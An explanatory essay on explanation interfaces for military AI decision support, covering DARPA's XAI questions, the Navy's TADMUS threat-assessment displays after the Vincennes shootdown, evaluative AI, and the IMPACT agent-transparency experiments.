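# Explanation interfaces for military decision makers: answering why, how and when about an AI recommendation

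## The three questions and what a military decision maker needs from the answers

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system that lets a user question its output. It may be a list of evidence beside a recommendation, a control for trying other assumptions, or a dialogue in ordinary language. Armed forces care about such interfaces because a growing share of their software makes recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the uses of military decision-support AI include identifying friendly and enemy forces, routing units, allocating supplies and setting priorities for medical care. In each of these, the software proposes an action, plan or classification, and a commander, staff officer or console operator decides on it. That person is accountable for the result whether or not the recommendation made sense.

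In August 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, invited proposals from universities and companies. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions or recommendations and therefore has to understand the rationale for them. The programme's manager briefed bidders the next day, and the briefing, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), listed six questions such a user might put to the system. Two are about why ("Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?"), three are about when ("When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"), and only one is about how ("How do I correct an error?").

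### An aircraft labelled hostile

An invented case shows how the questions differ. A warship's radar system keeps a track, or record, of an object it has detected, and an AI classifier labels the track hostile. The officer on watch has to accept the label, change it or wait. The display gives four reasons for the label: the aircraft is descending, it is heading for the ship, it came from an airfield that enemy fighters use, and its transponder, which identifies it by radio, has not replied to the ship.

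A full answer to why the label is hostile includes all four reasons. If the officer asks why it is hostile and not an airliner, the only reason left is the missing transponder reply, because airliners also descend, an airliner on this route would also cross the ship's position, and the airfield has civil flights too. This narrower answer is a contrastive explanation, which gives the reasons for one option over a named alternative and omits whatever fits both. An officer who knows that the ship's receiver has been dropping replies since the morning can then see within seconds that the label has little support. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) treats contrastive explanations as closely related to counterfactual ones, which show how the output would differ if an input changed. For this track, a counterfactual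 line on the display might read "a civil transponder reply would change the label to neutral".

None of this shows how often the classifier is right. It may do well over open ocean and badly beside a busy air corridor, and the officer needs to know which of those situations the ship is in. That requires a record of the system's results across many tracks, as well as its operating limits, the conditions in which testing has shown that it works. Researchers distinguish local explanations, which account for a single output, from global explanations, which describe the behaviour of the system as a whole. Why questions call for local explanations, and questions about success and failure call for global ones. "When can I trust you?" calls for both, since the officer has to apply a general record to one particular aircraft. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes interviews by Hoffman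 and colleagues in which users needed both kinds of explanation and sometimes wanted the global one to refer to particular cases.

Correcting the error on this ship takes at least two fixes. The officer can relabel the track at once, but somebody else, probably ashore and weeks later, has to stop the classifier from treating a faulty receiver as a silent aircraft.

### What became of the how question

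Gunning's slides list the user's six questions before the programme's hoped-for success and the six statements that replace them afterwards. Five of the statements match their questions well enough. For example, "Why did you do that?" becomes "I understand why". The sixth does not match, because "How do I correct an error?" becomes "I know why you erred". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) includes the same two lists with the same mismatch.

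The officer who learns about the receiver knows why the system erred, but the screen still shows a hostile label, and the classifier will make the same mistake with the next airliner. Knowing the cause makes the fault easier to fix. The repair also requires a control that can change the system, a person with the authority to use it, and a check afterwards that the change worked and did no damage elsewhere.

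DARPA was open about this gap. Its call for proposals says that users could "perhaps" correct the system's mistakes, but that this would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time, and its slides list correction as "Extra Credit". That was a fair judgement in 2016, because a neural network contains no rule about receivers that a user could find and amend, and retraining it on a few corrected examples can change its behaviour on other cases. But it meant that a development team could deliver everything in DARPA's "after" picture without giving the user any way to change anything.

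Part of the answer to the how question lies outside the software. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military units appoint a responsible AI officer to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps, so that the same errors do not recur. An interface can support that work with a single button that saves the track, the displayed reasons and the user's correction, which would give the people ashore a record to review.

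### Who asks, and how long they have

DARPA's call for proposals describes an intelligence analyst whose software flags items in large collections of data. The analyst removes false alarms, watches for drift (a model losing accuracy as new data diverges from its training data) and judges whether each item supports or contradicts a hypothesis. An explanation helps the analyst decide whether to discard an item, spend more resources on it or report it as evidence. An analyst with minutes or hours available can read the source material.

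An operator supervising a weapon or a vehicle has little time to study an explanation. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) compares the operator to a pilot who gets an alert from the autopilot, when there is very little time to understand the problem and the remedy may be a stop button. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide to explanation methods, likewise concludes that explanations of recommendations during a military operation must be simple and leave time to react. Few of the methods it covered suited such conditions, and many took too much computation. A useful answer for the operator is probably one or two facts that help them decide whether to accept the recommendation, reject it or stop the system.

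A planning staff may have hours to compare courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses. Staff officers can change an assumption, ask for another plan or go back to the data. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, therefore requires each recommendation to come with a justification that staff can trace to the data sources consulted. The paper gives no evidence that traceable sources lead a staff to reject bad plans.

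The commander must also justify the decision to others, perhaps long afterwards. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the legal question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the sense of telling lawful targets from civilians, if nobody can explain its outcome. A commander with an adequate answer can approve the recommendation, refuse it or demand a second source. Without that answer, refusing is still possible, but a commander who approves has little to put before an inquiry. The interface therefore has to preserve what it displayed at the time, because an explanation generated a month later would not show what the commander knew when deciding.

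One person can fill more than one of these roles. Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees took up the viewpoints of roles other than their own, and the watch officer who had forty seconds to decide on Monday may be explaining the decision to investigators on Tuesday. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) suggests layers of explanation for this reason, from the single case to the whole system. On the ship, the top layer would show the missing transponder reply, and the layers beneath it would show the sensor history and the test record.

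### Whether the operator needs reasons at all

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that the people who deploy a system gain much from explanations of its outputs. Soldiers learn in training when a weapon works and when it does not, and they can use it responsibly without an engineer's knowledge of it. Wood compares more opaque AI to animals in combat roles, whose human partners have to predict their behaviour but can manage without a full explanation of it. On this view, explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, and may even do harm if having them leads users to think the system needs less care.

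Much of this seems right for an operator with only seconds to decide, but the argument depends heavily on missions resembling the training. According to DARPA's call for proposals, operating conditions often vary from the original design specifications, and units will find unanticipated uses for their systems. The test record then no longer covers the case, and a strange reason for a single output may be the only warning. In the invented case, nobody had tested the classifier with a failing receiver, and the reason on the display revealed the fault.

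Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes the demand that a military AI system do what people expect from the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. A system can meet either demand without meeting the other. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, thinks that reliability, transparency and past performance are not enough, even together, to judge AI-enabled command systems, and proposes assessing how well a system fits its operating environment. This is a demanding form of the when question that a percentage on a screen does not answer.

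### Persuasive explanations and faithful ones

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still persuade the user to accept the output. Suppose the display on the warship had cited only the descent and the heading, when the classifier had relied on the missing transponder reply. Most officers would have found those reasons convincing, and the officer who knew about the receiver would have seen nothing in them to object to.

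DARPA's call for proposals allowed such explanations. It suggested several strategies, including model induction, which probes a finished model from outside and infers a simpler, approximate model of its behaviour. The call adds that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of the system's reasoning. Cabour and colleagues point out that models with a readable structure, such as decision trees, can yield more faithful interpretations than methods applied afterwards to a black box. They also note that more complex models have outperformed the readable ones, so choosing a model for its faithful explanations may mean accepting lower accuracy.

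Testers can check whether an explanation is faithful by giving the classifier the same track in level flight. If the label and confidence don't change, the descent did not affect the classification in the way shown on the display. A single test can mislead when several inputs overlap, so testers would vary them in combination. DARPA's list of measures includes asking users whether an explanation was clear and useful, but their answers cannot show whether it was faithful. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, write that AI must convince people that it decides for the right reasons, but an unfaithful explanation can also convince them of this.

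### Relying on the right recommendations

These answers are all meant to support appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and automation bias is the tendency to do so because it came from a machine. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting good advice because it came from an algorithm.

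Kahn and colleagues measured both in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. Most then saw advice attributed to an AI or to a human analyst and could switch their answer. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for civilians of similar age and education. The trials counted include those in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the rates estimated with the study's statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

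The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, which would make aversion by far the larger problem. That figure may be too high. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when a cadet switched answers, and their 516 trials are about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice. A cadet who was right from the start and didn't switch therefore seems to count as having rejected the AI's advice.

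Another result bears directly on answers to the "when" question. Some advice came with a statement that its source had been extensively tested under these conditions, and some with a statement that testing was still going on. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases with the first statement and 4.6% with the second. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. But they had varied the statements independently of whether the advice was right, so the cadets were influenced by a claim that did not predict accuracy in the experiment.

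Explanations can also change how much people rely on a system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract (reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026), the experiments gave strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, and explanation features reduced it. That reduction is an improvement only if the additional recommendations people accepted were correct.

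### What a good answer would have to do

The table gives a standard for each of DARPA's questions. The tests for the why and when questions assess what users do with an answer, consistent with Gunning and Aha's view that an explanation should be judged by how much it helps its user. The test for the how question assesses the repaired system.

| Question | Decision the answer serves | What it must contain | How to test it |
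|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Accept or reject this recommendation | The few inputs that actually drove the output, with their sources | Include recommendations that rest on a wrong reason and count how many users notice |
| Why not something else? | Choose between the recommendation and a named alternative | Only the evidence that separates the two | Compare users' choices with and without the answer |
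| When do you succeed? | Give the system a task or keep it with people | The conditions of past tests and the results in each | Have users forecast its results on new cases |
| When do you fail? | Decide where to add a second sensor or a human check | Known failure conditions, and a warning when they are present | Have users pick out likely failures before anyone reveals the outcomes |
| When can I trust you? | Decide how much checking this output gets | Whether the present case lies within the operating limits, and how far stated confidence has matched results | See whether acceptance rises for right outputs and falls for wrong ones |
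| How do I correct an error? | Override now, and request a lasting repair | What the user can change, who can change the rest, and what each change will affect | Rerun the failed case after the fix, along with cases that were right before |

The when rows are the hardest to satisfy honestly, because a list of failures compiled after the fact always looks complete. A tester has to write down the predicted failures before running the cases, and some of those cases should be near the edge of the operating limits. The how row takes the most patience. On the warship, relabelling one track takes a second but doesn't show that the next one will be labelled correctly. Verifying a fix means running the repaired classifier on the same airliner with the receiver still broken, and then on a real attacker with its transponder off, to check that it still labels the attacker hostile.

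## Evidence for and against a threat: the US Navy's TADMUS displays

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was attacking them. The airliner had taken off only seven minutes earlier. In that time, people in the ship's combat information centre reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's own recordings showed it climbing. The year before, the captain of another American ship, the USS Stark, had made the opposite mistake by judging an approaching Iraqi jet to be harmless, and its missiles killed dozens of his crew.

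Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, give these two incidents as the reason for the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. A display that merely made officers readier or slower to shoot would have lowered the risk of one kind of disaster by raising the risk of the other. The programme built a prototype for the two decision makers, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who work as a pair in the combat information centre. Its software, simple by today's standards, compared sensor data with preset criteria and sorted the results under a fixed list of possible conclusions.

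Sorting the evidence for and against a threat is difficult because most facts about an aircraft fit more than one conclusion. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. A low-flying aircraft may slow down to get better targeting information or for some innocent reason. Hutchins and colleagues count about twelve variables that an officer with complete data would use, and two or three of them are rarely enough to decide whether an aircraft is a threat.

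Officers also had to carry much of this in their heads. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes baseline tests in which experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, mixed up climbing and descending aircraft, and misremembered which aircraft they had taken actions against. Some kept their first assessment for a whole scenario regardless of new information.

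Morrison and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of how Navy officers assess a situation. It found that 87% of the information exchanges used for this involved matching an aircraft's features to something the officer had met before. In 12%, the officer constructed a story to explain facts that did not fit together. The TADMUS designers built displays to support both ways of reasoning.

### Commands and reasons

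Human factors researchers distinguish between command displays and status displays. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that a command display tells the user what to do without showing the reasons, while a status display includes the "why" by showing what is known about the situation. On the Vincennes, a command display might have read "engage", whereas a status display would have shown the aircraft's altitude going up.

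An officer who sees only a command has to infer the situation that would justify it. Hutchins and colleagues cite research by Andre and Wickens in which people performed better with a status aid, apparently because they didn't have to make that inference. Hutchins and colleagues add that an officer would want a mental checklist of reasons before giving the order to engage.

Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, showed draft displays to seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers. Users in these early evaluations asked to see raw data before deciding to engage, so the designers made it available for every contact.

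Hutchins and colleagues describe all six of the prototype's modules as status displays, but that description doesn't quite fit two of them. One gives the system's own assessment of whether a track is a threat, and another names the actions to take, so the officers were getting a recommendation with the underlying evidence available.

### The six modules

The top half of the screen was for quick decisions about whether to shoot. The track summary gave an aircraft's bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, along with the verdict. The track history drew the aircraft's path as a line, so an officer could see whether it was climbing without having to remember its earlier altitude. It also showed the range at which the aircraft could release a weapon and the range of the ship's own weapons. At the bottom of the screen, a priority list ranked the tracks by urgency and gave the latest alert and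 next action for each.

The third module in the top half, the response manager, dealt with omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure, which made up most of the errors recorded in earlier experiments. For the selected track, it listed preplanned actions as bars on a range scale. Each bar covered the ranges at which the action would be effective, and a moving pointer marked the aircraft's current range. The bars were labeled with commands, such as to start electronic countermeasures, and the pointer gave the reason for an action by showing that the aircraft was close enough for it to work.

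That explains why the officer should act now. Whether to use countermeasures at all depends on what the aircraft is, and misidentifying an airliner would produce a well-timed plan against it. The draft that Rummel showed officers at least stated the assumed identification at the top of the window, in a line reading "Assumed platform: FIGHTER".

The officers also worried about keeping the response manager up to date. In one draft, they had to press a button to confirm each action. One officer worked out that six actions in three minutes meant two confirmations a minute for a single track, or one every ten seconds for three tracks. He doubted the record would ever be accurate.

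Comparison to normal values supported the officers' habit of recognising an aircraft by its features. For each of eight parameters, a coloured chip showed whether the track fitted the typical values for a threat or a non-threat, did not fit them, or was unknown. In the 1995 draft, the parameters included speed, altitude, radar emissions, the transponder reply and the place of origin. Moving the cursor over a chip displayed the detail. For radar emissions, this might be a Cyrano IV, a radar associated with the F-1 fighter and its Exocet missile. Previously, the officer had to get that information by voice from the electronic warfare operator.

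Several of the officers Rummel interviewed distrusted this module. One found the table of chips more usable than an alternative graph of speed against altitude, but also more dangerous, because pilots do not always fly within the specified limits. Another pointed out that a column half full of yellow, the colour for uncertain values, was as informative as a completely green one, because both types of aircraft were still possible. A commanding officer had tried a similar table in training exercises and found that people who followed it blindly could shoot friendly aircraft.

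They complained that the colours made a set of possibilities look like a ranking. Officers in the later evaluation did not much like the module or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

The "basis for assessment" module listed the evidence for and against a hypothesis, such as "threat", and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it. The officer could then select a different hypothesis and see how the same data supported or contradicted it. The design drew on work by the psychologists Pennington and Hastie, who found that people facing contradictory evidence build a story for each possible conclusion and use assumptions to explain away the evidence that does not fit. The designers hoped that showing the stories side by side would stop officers from settling on the first one, and so prevent attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft.

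### Track 7013

Rummel includes a draft of this display for an ambiguous aircraft, track 7013. The draft offered three explanations of what the aircraft was doing. It had no separate list of counter-evidence, because the designers expected a fact against one hypothesis to rule it out or to support another.

| | Attack | Harassment | Aircraft in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | Descending; accelerating; hostile take-off site; no response to warnings; likely fighter; off commercial route | Descending; accelerating; no response to warnings; likely fighter; off commercial route; intelligence suggests harassment | Descending; accelerating; constant course; moderate speed; no fire-control radar |
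| Assumptions | Its fire-control radar has failed | Its fire-control radar has failed | Its transponder, radio and navigation have all failed |

An officer who reads only the evidence for an attack sees six reasons to expect one. Two of them, "descending" and "accelerating", appear in every column, so they favour none of the explanations. Three more also appear under harassment. Only the hostile take-off site distinguishes an attack from harassment, and an intelligence report that harassment is likely counts against an attack.

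The assumptions weaken the case further. An attacking fighter would normally use fire-control radar to aim, and the ship has detected none from this aircraft. To conclude that it is attacking, the officer has to assume that the fighter's radar has broken down, which nothing in the evidence suggests. A display that showed only "attack" and six supporting facts would have hidden this problem, even though all six facts were true.

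The officer can also use an assumption to decide what to find out next. Morrison and colleagues give the example of assuming that the aircraft is carrying a weapon. If a friendly aircraft is nearby, the officer can send it to look. For 7013, the officer might also ask whether any ship picked up the aircraft's radar earlier in the flight, since a breakdown would be less plausible if the radar was working an hour ago.

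The list of assumptions can also mislead. Distress seems far-fetched when it requires three separate failures, but a single electrical fault could cause all of them. The attack hypothesis has the reverse problem, because a silent radar can have causes other than a breakdown. One of Rummel's officers said that a hostile pilot would turn off anything that emits and try to create confusion. If the display had listed "the pilot is keeping the radar off on purpose", an attack would have looked much more likely. So the display reveals a weak conclusion only if its designers have first looked for the most plausible assumption that would reconcile that conclusion with the evidence.

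Rummel also tried a shorter version, in effect a contrastive explanation, which left out any evidence common to all three hypotheses. For 7013 it would have removed "descending" and "accelerating". Nine of the eleven officers who compared the two versions preferred the full lists. Some did not want the system to withhold information. Another concern was that the same item can mean different things under different hypotheses, since an aircraft accelerating to attack does not look like one accelerating in an emergency. Two officers suggested dimming the shared items or listing them separately, which seems a sensible compromise.

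### The 1996 evaluation

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the whole system with eight teams of experienced officers in a simulator of a ship's combat information centre. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order between teams. The scenarios packed many contacts into a short time, and many were highly ambiguous.

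At set points, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, possibly because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious by then. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not warn or illuminate more aircraft with radar, though some of the experts thought these provocative actions were a poor measure of performance in such scenarios.

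The teams also talked less and passed on sensor data significantly less often (t(15) = 2.16, p < .05), presumably because officers could read the values themselves. They rated the prototype 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use.

These are good results for the package as a whole but weak evidence for showing officers the case for and against a threat, because the researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately. Observers checked once a minute and found the two senior officers attending to the prototype in 66% of the checks, mostly using the top half of the screen, which held the quick displays. The officers said the basis for assessment helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but nobody measured whether it prevented any.

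The paper does not report how many harmless aircraft the teams engaged with and without the prototype. That figure bears most directly on the Vincennes, and a system that produces more defensive action could conceivably increase such engagements. The abstract also overstates the results. It reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but the results show no overall difference in the number of clarification messages. With the prototype, teams sent fewer about speed and altitude and somewhat more about ambiguous orders.

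The officers also often asked for a way to override the system's priorities and threat assessments. In the version they had used, an officer who read the evidence for a wrong verdict and disagreed with it apparently had to work around that verdict for the rest of the scenario. Morrison and colleagues think this mattered because officers reason in steps, for example by settling a track's priority and then using it to interpret further data. The published descriptions of the modules also don't mention any record of how often the system's verdicts had been right, so the officers could examine the reasons for a verdict without learning when to trust the system.

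### Usability and service

The second version, DSS-2, used two touch screens and added a map, which the officers had asked for. Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, tested it against three goals. Participants were to complete 90% of their tasks successfully, rate the system at least "somewhat easy" to use, and be at least "somewhat satisfied" with it. DSS-2 met only the satisfaction goal. All the participants said they enjoyed working with it and thought it would be a significant step forward, so their enthusiasm was a poor guide to whether they could operate it. They rated six components individually, but not the basis for assessment.

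DSS-2 was still a prototype, and a formal shipboard test was planned for 1999. In June 1999, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described the programme's final experiment, which would combine the displays with training. The displays still ran beside a training simulator without exchanging data with it, and role players smoothed over any discrepancies between the two. Neither account records a ship putting the design into service.

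### Starting from the user's hypothesis

The Navy prototype presented its recommendation first, and Hutchins and colleagues expected an officer who questioned it to turn to the basis for assessment to find out why the system had made it. The computer scientist Tim Miller has since argued that such systems should drop the recommendation. His paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) cites research in which people ignored recommendations they distrusted, followed wrong ones blindly, and did not engage with explanations enough to decide better. He argues that these problems arise because a recommendation takes control away from the decision maker, and because people do not normally reach a judgement by accepting or rejecting a ready-made answer. In his alternative, evaluative AI, people put forward their own hypotheses and the machine supplies evidence for and against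 each.

An officer could ask whether track 7013 was attacking, and then whether it was an aircraft in distress. The officer might also ask whether it was a friendly aircraft coming home with a dead transponder, a hypothesis the draft display did not offer on its first page. The system could answer only if it held data on how such aircraft behave, which limits the hypotheses an officer can test.

Under Miller's approach, an officer already convinced of an attack may ask only about an attack. The system would still show the evidence against it, but the officer would not see the innocent explanation unless the system suggested it. The Navy design partly avoided this risk because its basis for assessment showed alternatives without waiting for the officer to think of them. Officers who fix on their first assessment, as some did in the baseline tests, probably need that prompting.

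Miller's group tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) by asking people to judge house prices. Some participants got a recommendation with an explanation, some an explanation alone, and some evidence for and against each hypothesis. Those given evidence for and against made more accurate decisions than either of the other groups and relied less on the model, but they were slightly more likely than the group given recommendations to reject the model's help when it was right.

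The evidence in that study carried numbers, called weights of evidence. A weight compares how probable a fact is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight = log [ P(fact given the hypothesis) / P(fact given that the hypothesis is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of attacking aircraft ignore radio warnings and 30% of other aircraft on a similar path do so too. The ratio is 3, so this evidence alone would triple the odds of an attack, and its weight in base-10 logarithms is about +0.48. Suppose also that 20% of attackers still have their fire-control radar off at this range, as do practically all other aircraft. That ratio is 0.2 and the weight is about −0.70. The two weights add up to −0.22, so the odds of an attack fall to about 60% of what they were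 before either piece of evidence.

The sum is correct only if the facts are independent given the hypothesis. Descending and accelerating often go together, so adding a weight for each would count much the same evidence twice. The percentages are a bigger problem, because attacks on warships are rare. There is plenty of data on house sales, but many of the numbers on a naval display would have to be expert guesses. Showing three plain lists may therefore be more honest than showing a total to two decimal places.

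*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si and colleagues, 2024) tested a related design with 80 crowdworkers, who checked factual claims with the help of a language model or a search engine. People who read the model's explanations tended to believe them even when the explanations were wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, but they still did not do significantly better than people with a search engine. A language model can write a fluent case for a false claim, so listing evidence for both sides does not guarantee that either list is sound.

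*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 32 professional pilots who had to decide where to divert a flight. The study compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots follow their options before a diversion becomes necessary. Continuous support helped them reason forward from the situation and consider things beyond the system's limits. They decided faster when they had both, which suggests that a system can offer evidence and advice together. Neither experiment used Miller's method exactly, and none of the three involved officers identifying an unknown aircraft.

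### Time and effort

Well before Miller's paper, officers objected that weighing evidence takes time and effort. One commanding officer whom Rummel interviewed said that he could not stop to read the displays when time was short, and would not need them when he had time. Another thought the hypothesis window useful only for "academic reconstruction exercises", because he and his tactical action officer accepted the identification they were given and decided what to do about it. Miller's version takes even more effort, because the user has to come up with the hypotheses.

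The designers replied that officers already do this work from memory and over the voice circuits, and that a good display reduces it. Miller likewise argues that evidence fits the way people actually decide. The drop in messages about sensor data supports the designers to some extent, though the quick displays may have caused most of it. Officers can also do part of the work in advance. One suggested using the hypothesis window during the first 45 minutes of a watch to learn the background, and another would have used it to brief a captain. An officer who has already considered why a distant aircraft might be harmless only has to notice what changes as it comes closer.

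This reply is convincing for an aircraft that has been on the screen for half an hour. But the Iranian airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and for decisions of up to a minute or two, Hutchins and colleagues themselves recommended the track history, with its simple line, over the three lists. A short warning beside the verdict might work better for such fast decisions. An officer takes about a second longer to read "threat, if its fire-control radar has failed" than "threat". On the Vincennes, the equivalent would have been "threat, but climbing". The 1996 evaluation did not test such a label, and a fair test would have to compare how many harmless aircraft officers shot down with and without it.

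## Reasons, forecasts and uncertainty: the IMPACT planning agent

The Navy's researchers tested their six modules together, so nobody could tell which had helped the officers. Two decades later, researchers on a US Department of Defense project gave people a planning agent and added information to its display in steps. The simplest display showed only the agent's plan, and fuller ones added the reasons for the plan, a forecast of what would happen, and the uncertainties.

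IMPACT was a project whose name stands for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies. A UxV is any unmanned vehicle, whether it flies, drives or floats. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes IMPACT's approach as "play-calling". Instead of steering each vehicle, the operator picks a play, which is a template such as reconnaissance of a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles. One of the project's aims was an agent that could recommend the play.

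In the laboratory version, college students defended a simulated base with two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. For each mission, a simulated agent proposed plan A as its first choice and plan B as a back-up, and the student chose between them. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions. In those missions, the student had information that the agent lacked, such as a change in the commander's intent or a new intelligence report.

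This test was fairly favourable to explanations, because a student who could see what the agent had taken into account had a good chance of noticing what it had left out. The same display would probably have helped much less if plan A had been wrong because of a fault in the route calculation, or because of false sensor data that the student also believed.

### What each level shows

The displays followed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. Under this model, an agent is transparent if its operator can understand what it is doing, why, and what is likely to follow. The model draws on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean and projects what will happen next.

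Level 1 of the SAT model covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers predicted outcomes, including the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty of the prediction. Some experimenters later separated uncertainty from level 3 and labeled it U.

Suppose the agent proposes sending a boat to look at a suspicious vessel. At level 1, the student sees the boat and its route on a map. Level 2 adds that the agent chose the boat because it would arrive first. Level 3 adds an arrival time of six minutes and a high chance that the vessel's crew will notice the boat. U adds that the current is hard to predict, so the boat could be two minutes late. If the commander has just ordered that nobody be seen approaching, a student with only level 1 has to work out unaided that a boat is a poor choice. With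 level 2, the student can see that the agent was planning for speed, and with level 3, that the crew is likely to notice the boat, which would break the order.

Level 2 therefore answers "Why did you do that?", and giving the reasons for both plans partly answers "Why not something else?". Levels 3 and U answer part of the when question by helping the operator judge whether to trust this plan in this case. They don't show when the agent generally succeeds or fails, although the model has a place for a record of its past results. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017), a University of Adelaide thesis, lists the agent's history of performance and likelihood of error under level 3. However, accounts of the IMPACT displays mention forecasts for individual plans but no record of how earlier plans turned out. No level of the original model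 answers the how question, although a later version added communication from the operator back to the agent.

The levels do not have to build on each other. Chan points out that an operator with very little time might need only the agent's action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning. That could suit an officer with a minute to decide about an aircraft. But the experiments with SAT displays added each level to the ones before it, so they did not test a forecast without reasons.

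### The two IMPACT experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) compared three displays: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels, including uncertainty. Each student completed eight missions in a row with each display. When students could see the agent's reasons (level 2), they were significantly better at accepting plan A when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They did best with the full display. They took no longer to decide and reported no more workload, and they trusted the agent more and rated it as more usable.

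A second experiment separated the forecast from the uncertainty. The researchers moved most of the explanation to a panel below the map and replaced the pie chart with text and sliding bars. Students again did best with the fullest display, both at accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones. Workload did not change significantly, but this time responses took significantly longer. The journal version, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), calls this a small loss of timeliness, which may be true for someone guarding a base against a slow boat but not for someone facing a missile.

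Published accounts of this second experiment differ on what its three displays showed. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the plainest display included the agent's reasoning, the second added forecasts, and the third added uncertainty. In the abstract by Stowers and colleagues, the plainest display was a map with vehicle locations and proposed routes, the second added reasoning, and the third added uncertainties. If the abstract is right, some of the improvement may have come from the reasons. If the other account is right, students who already had the reasons made better decisions when they also had forecasts and uncertainty, so the result is evidence about the "when" question.

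The 2018 account is probably correct, since Chan's description agrees with it. Even if it is, the significant improvement in students' choices was between the display with reasons alone and the display with everything, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from showing uncertainty and how much from the forecast.

### The score for always accepting plan A

A student who ignored the display and always chose plan A would have been right in five of the eight missions, or 62.5%. An explanation is worth having only if it helps people beat that score, because a commander could match it by letting the agent carry out its first choice unchecked. A statistically significant difference between displays does not show that any of them meets this standard. Accuracy could rise significantly from 45% to 60%, for example, and students with the best display would still have done worse than if they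 had always chosen plan A.

Two rates determine whether a student beats the rule. Let *h* be the share of right recommendations that the student accepts, and *r* the share of wrong ones that the student rejects. Then

accuracy = (5*h* + 3*r*) / 8

This is greater than 5/8 only when *r* is greater than (5/3)(1 − *h*). A student who rejects one in five good plans must therefore reject more than a third of the bad ones to exceed 5/8. The table shows four invented students in a block of eight missions.

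| Student | Right plans accepted (of 5) | Wrong plans rejected (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 5 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Suspicious | 3 | 2 | 62.5% |
| Mostly agrees | 5 | 1 | 75% |
| Checks each plan | 4 | 2 | 75% |

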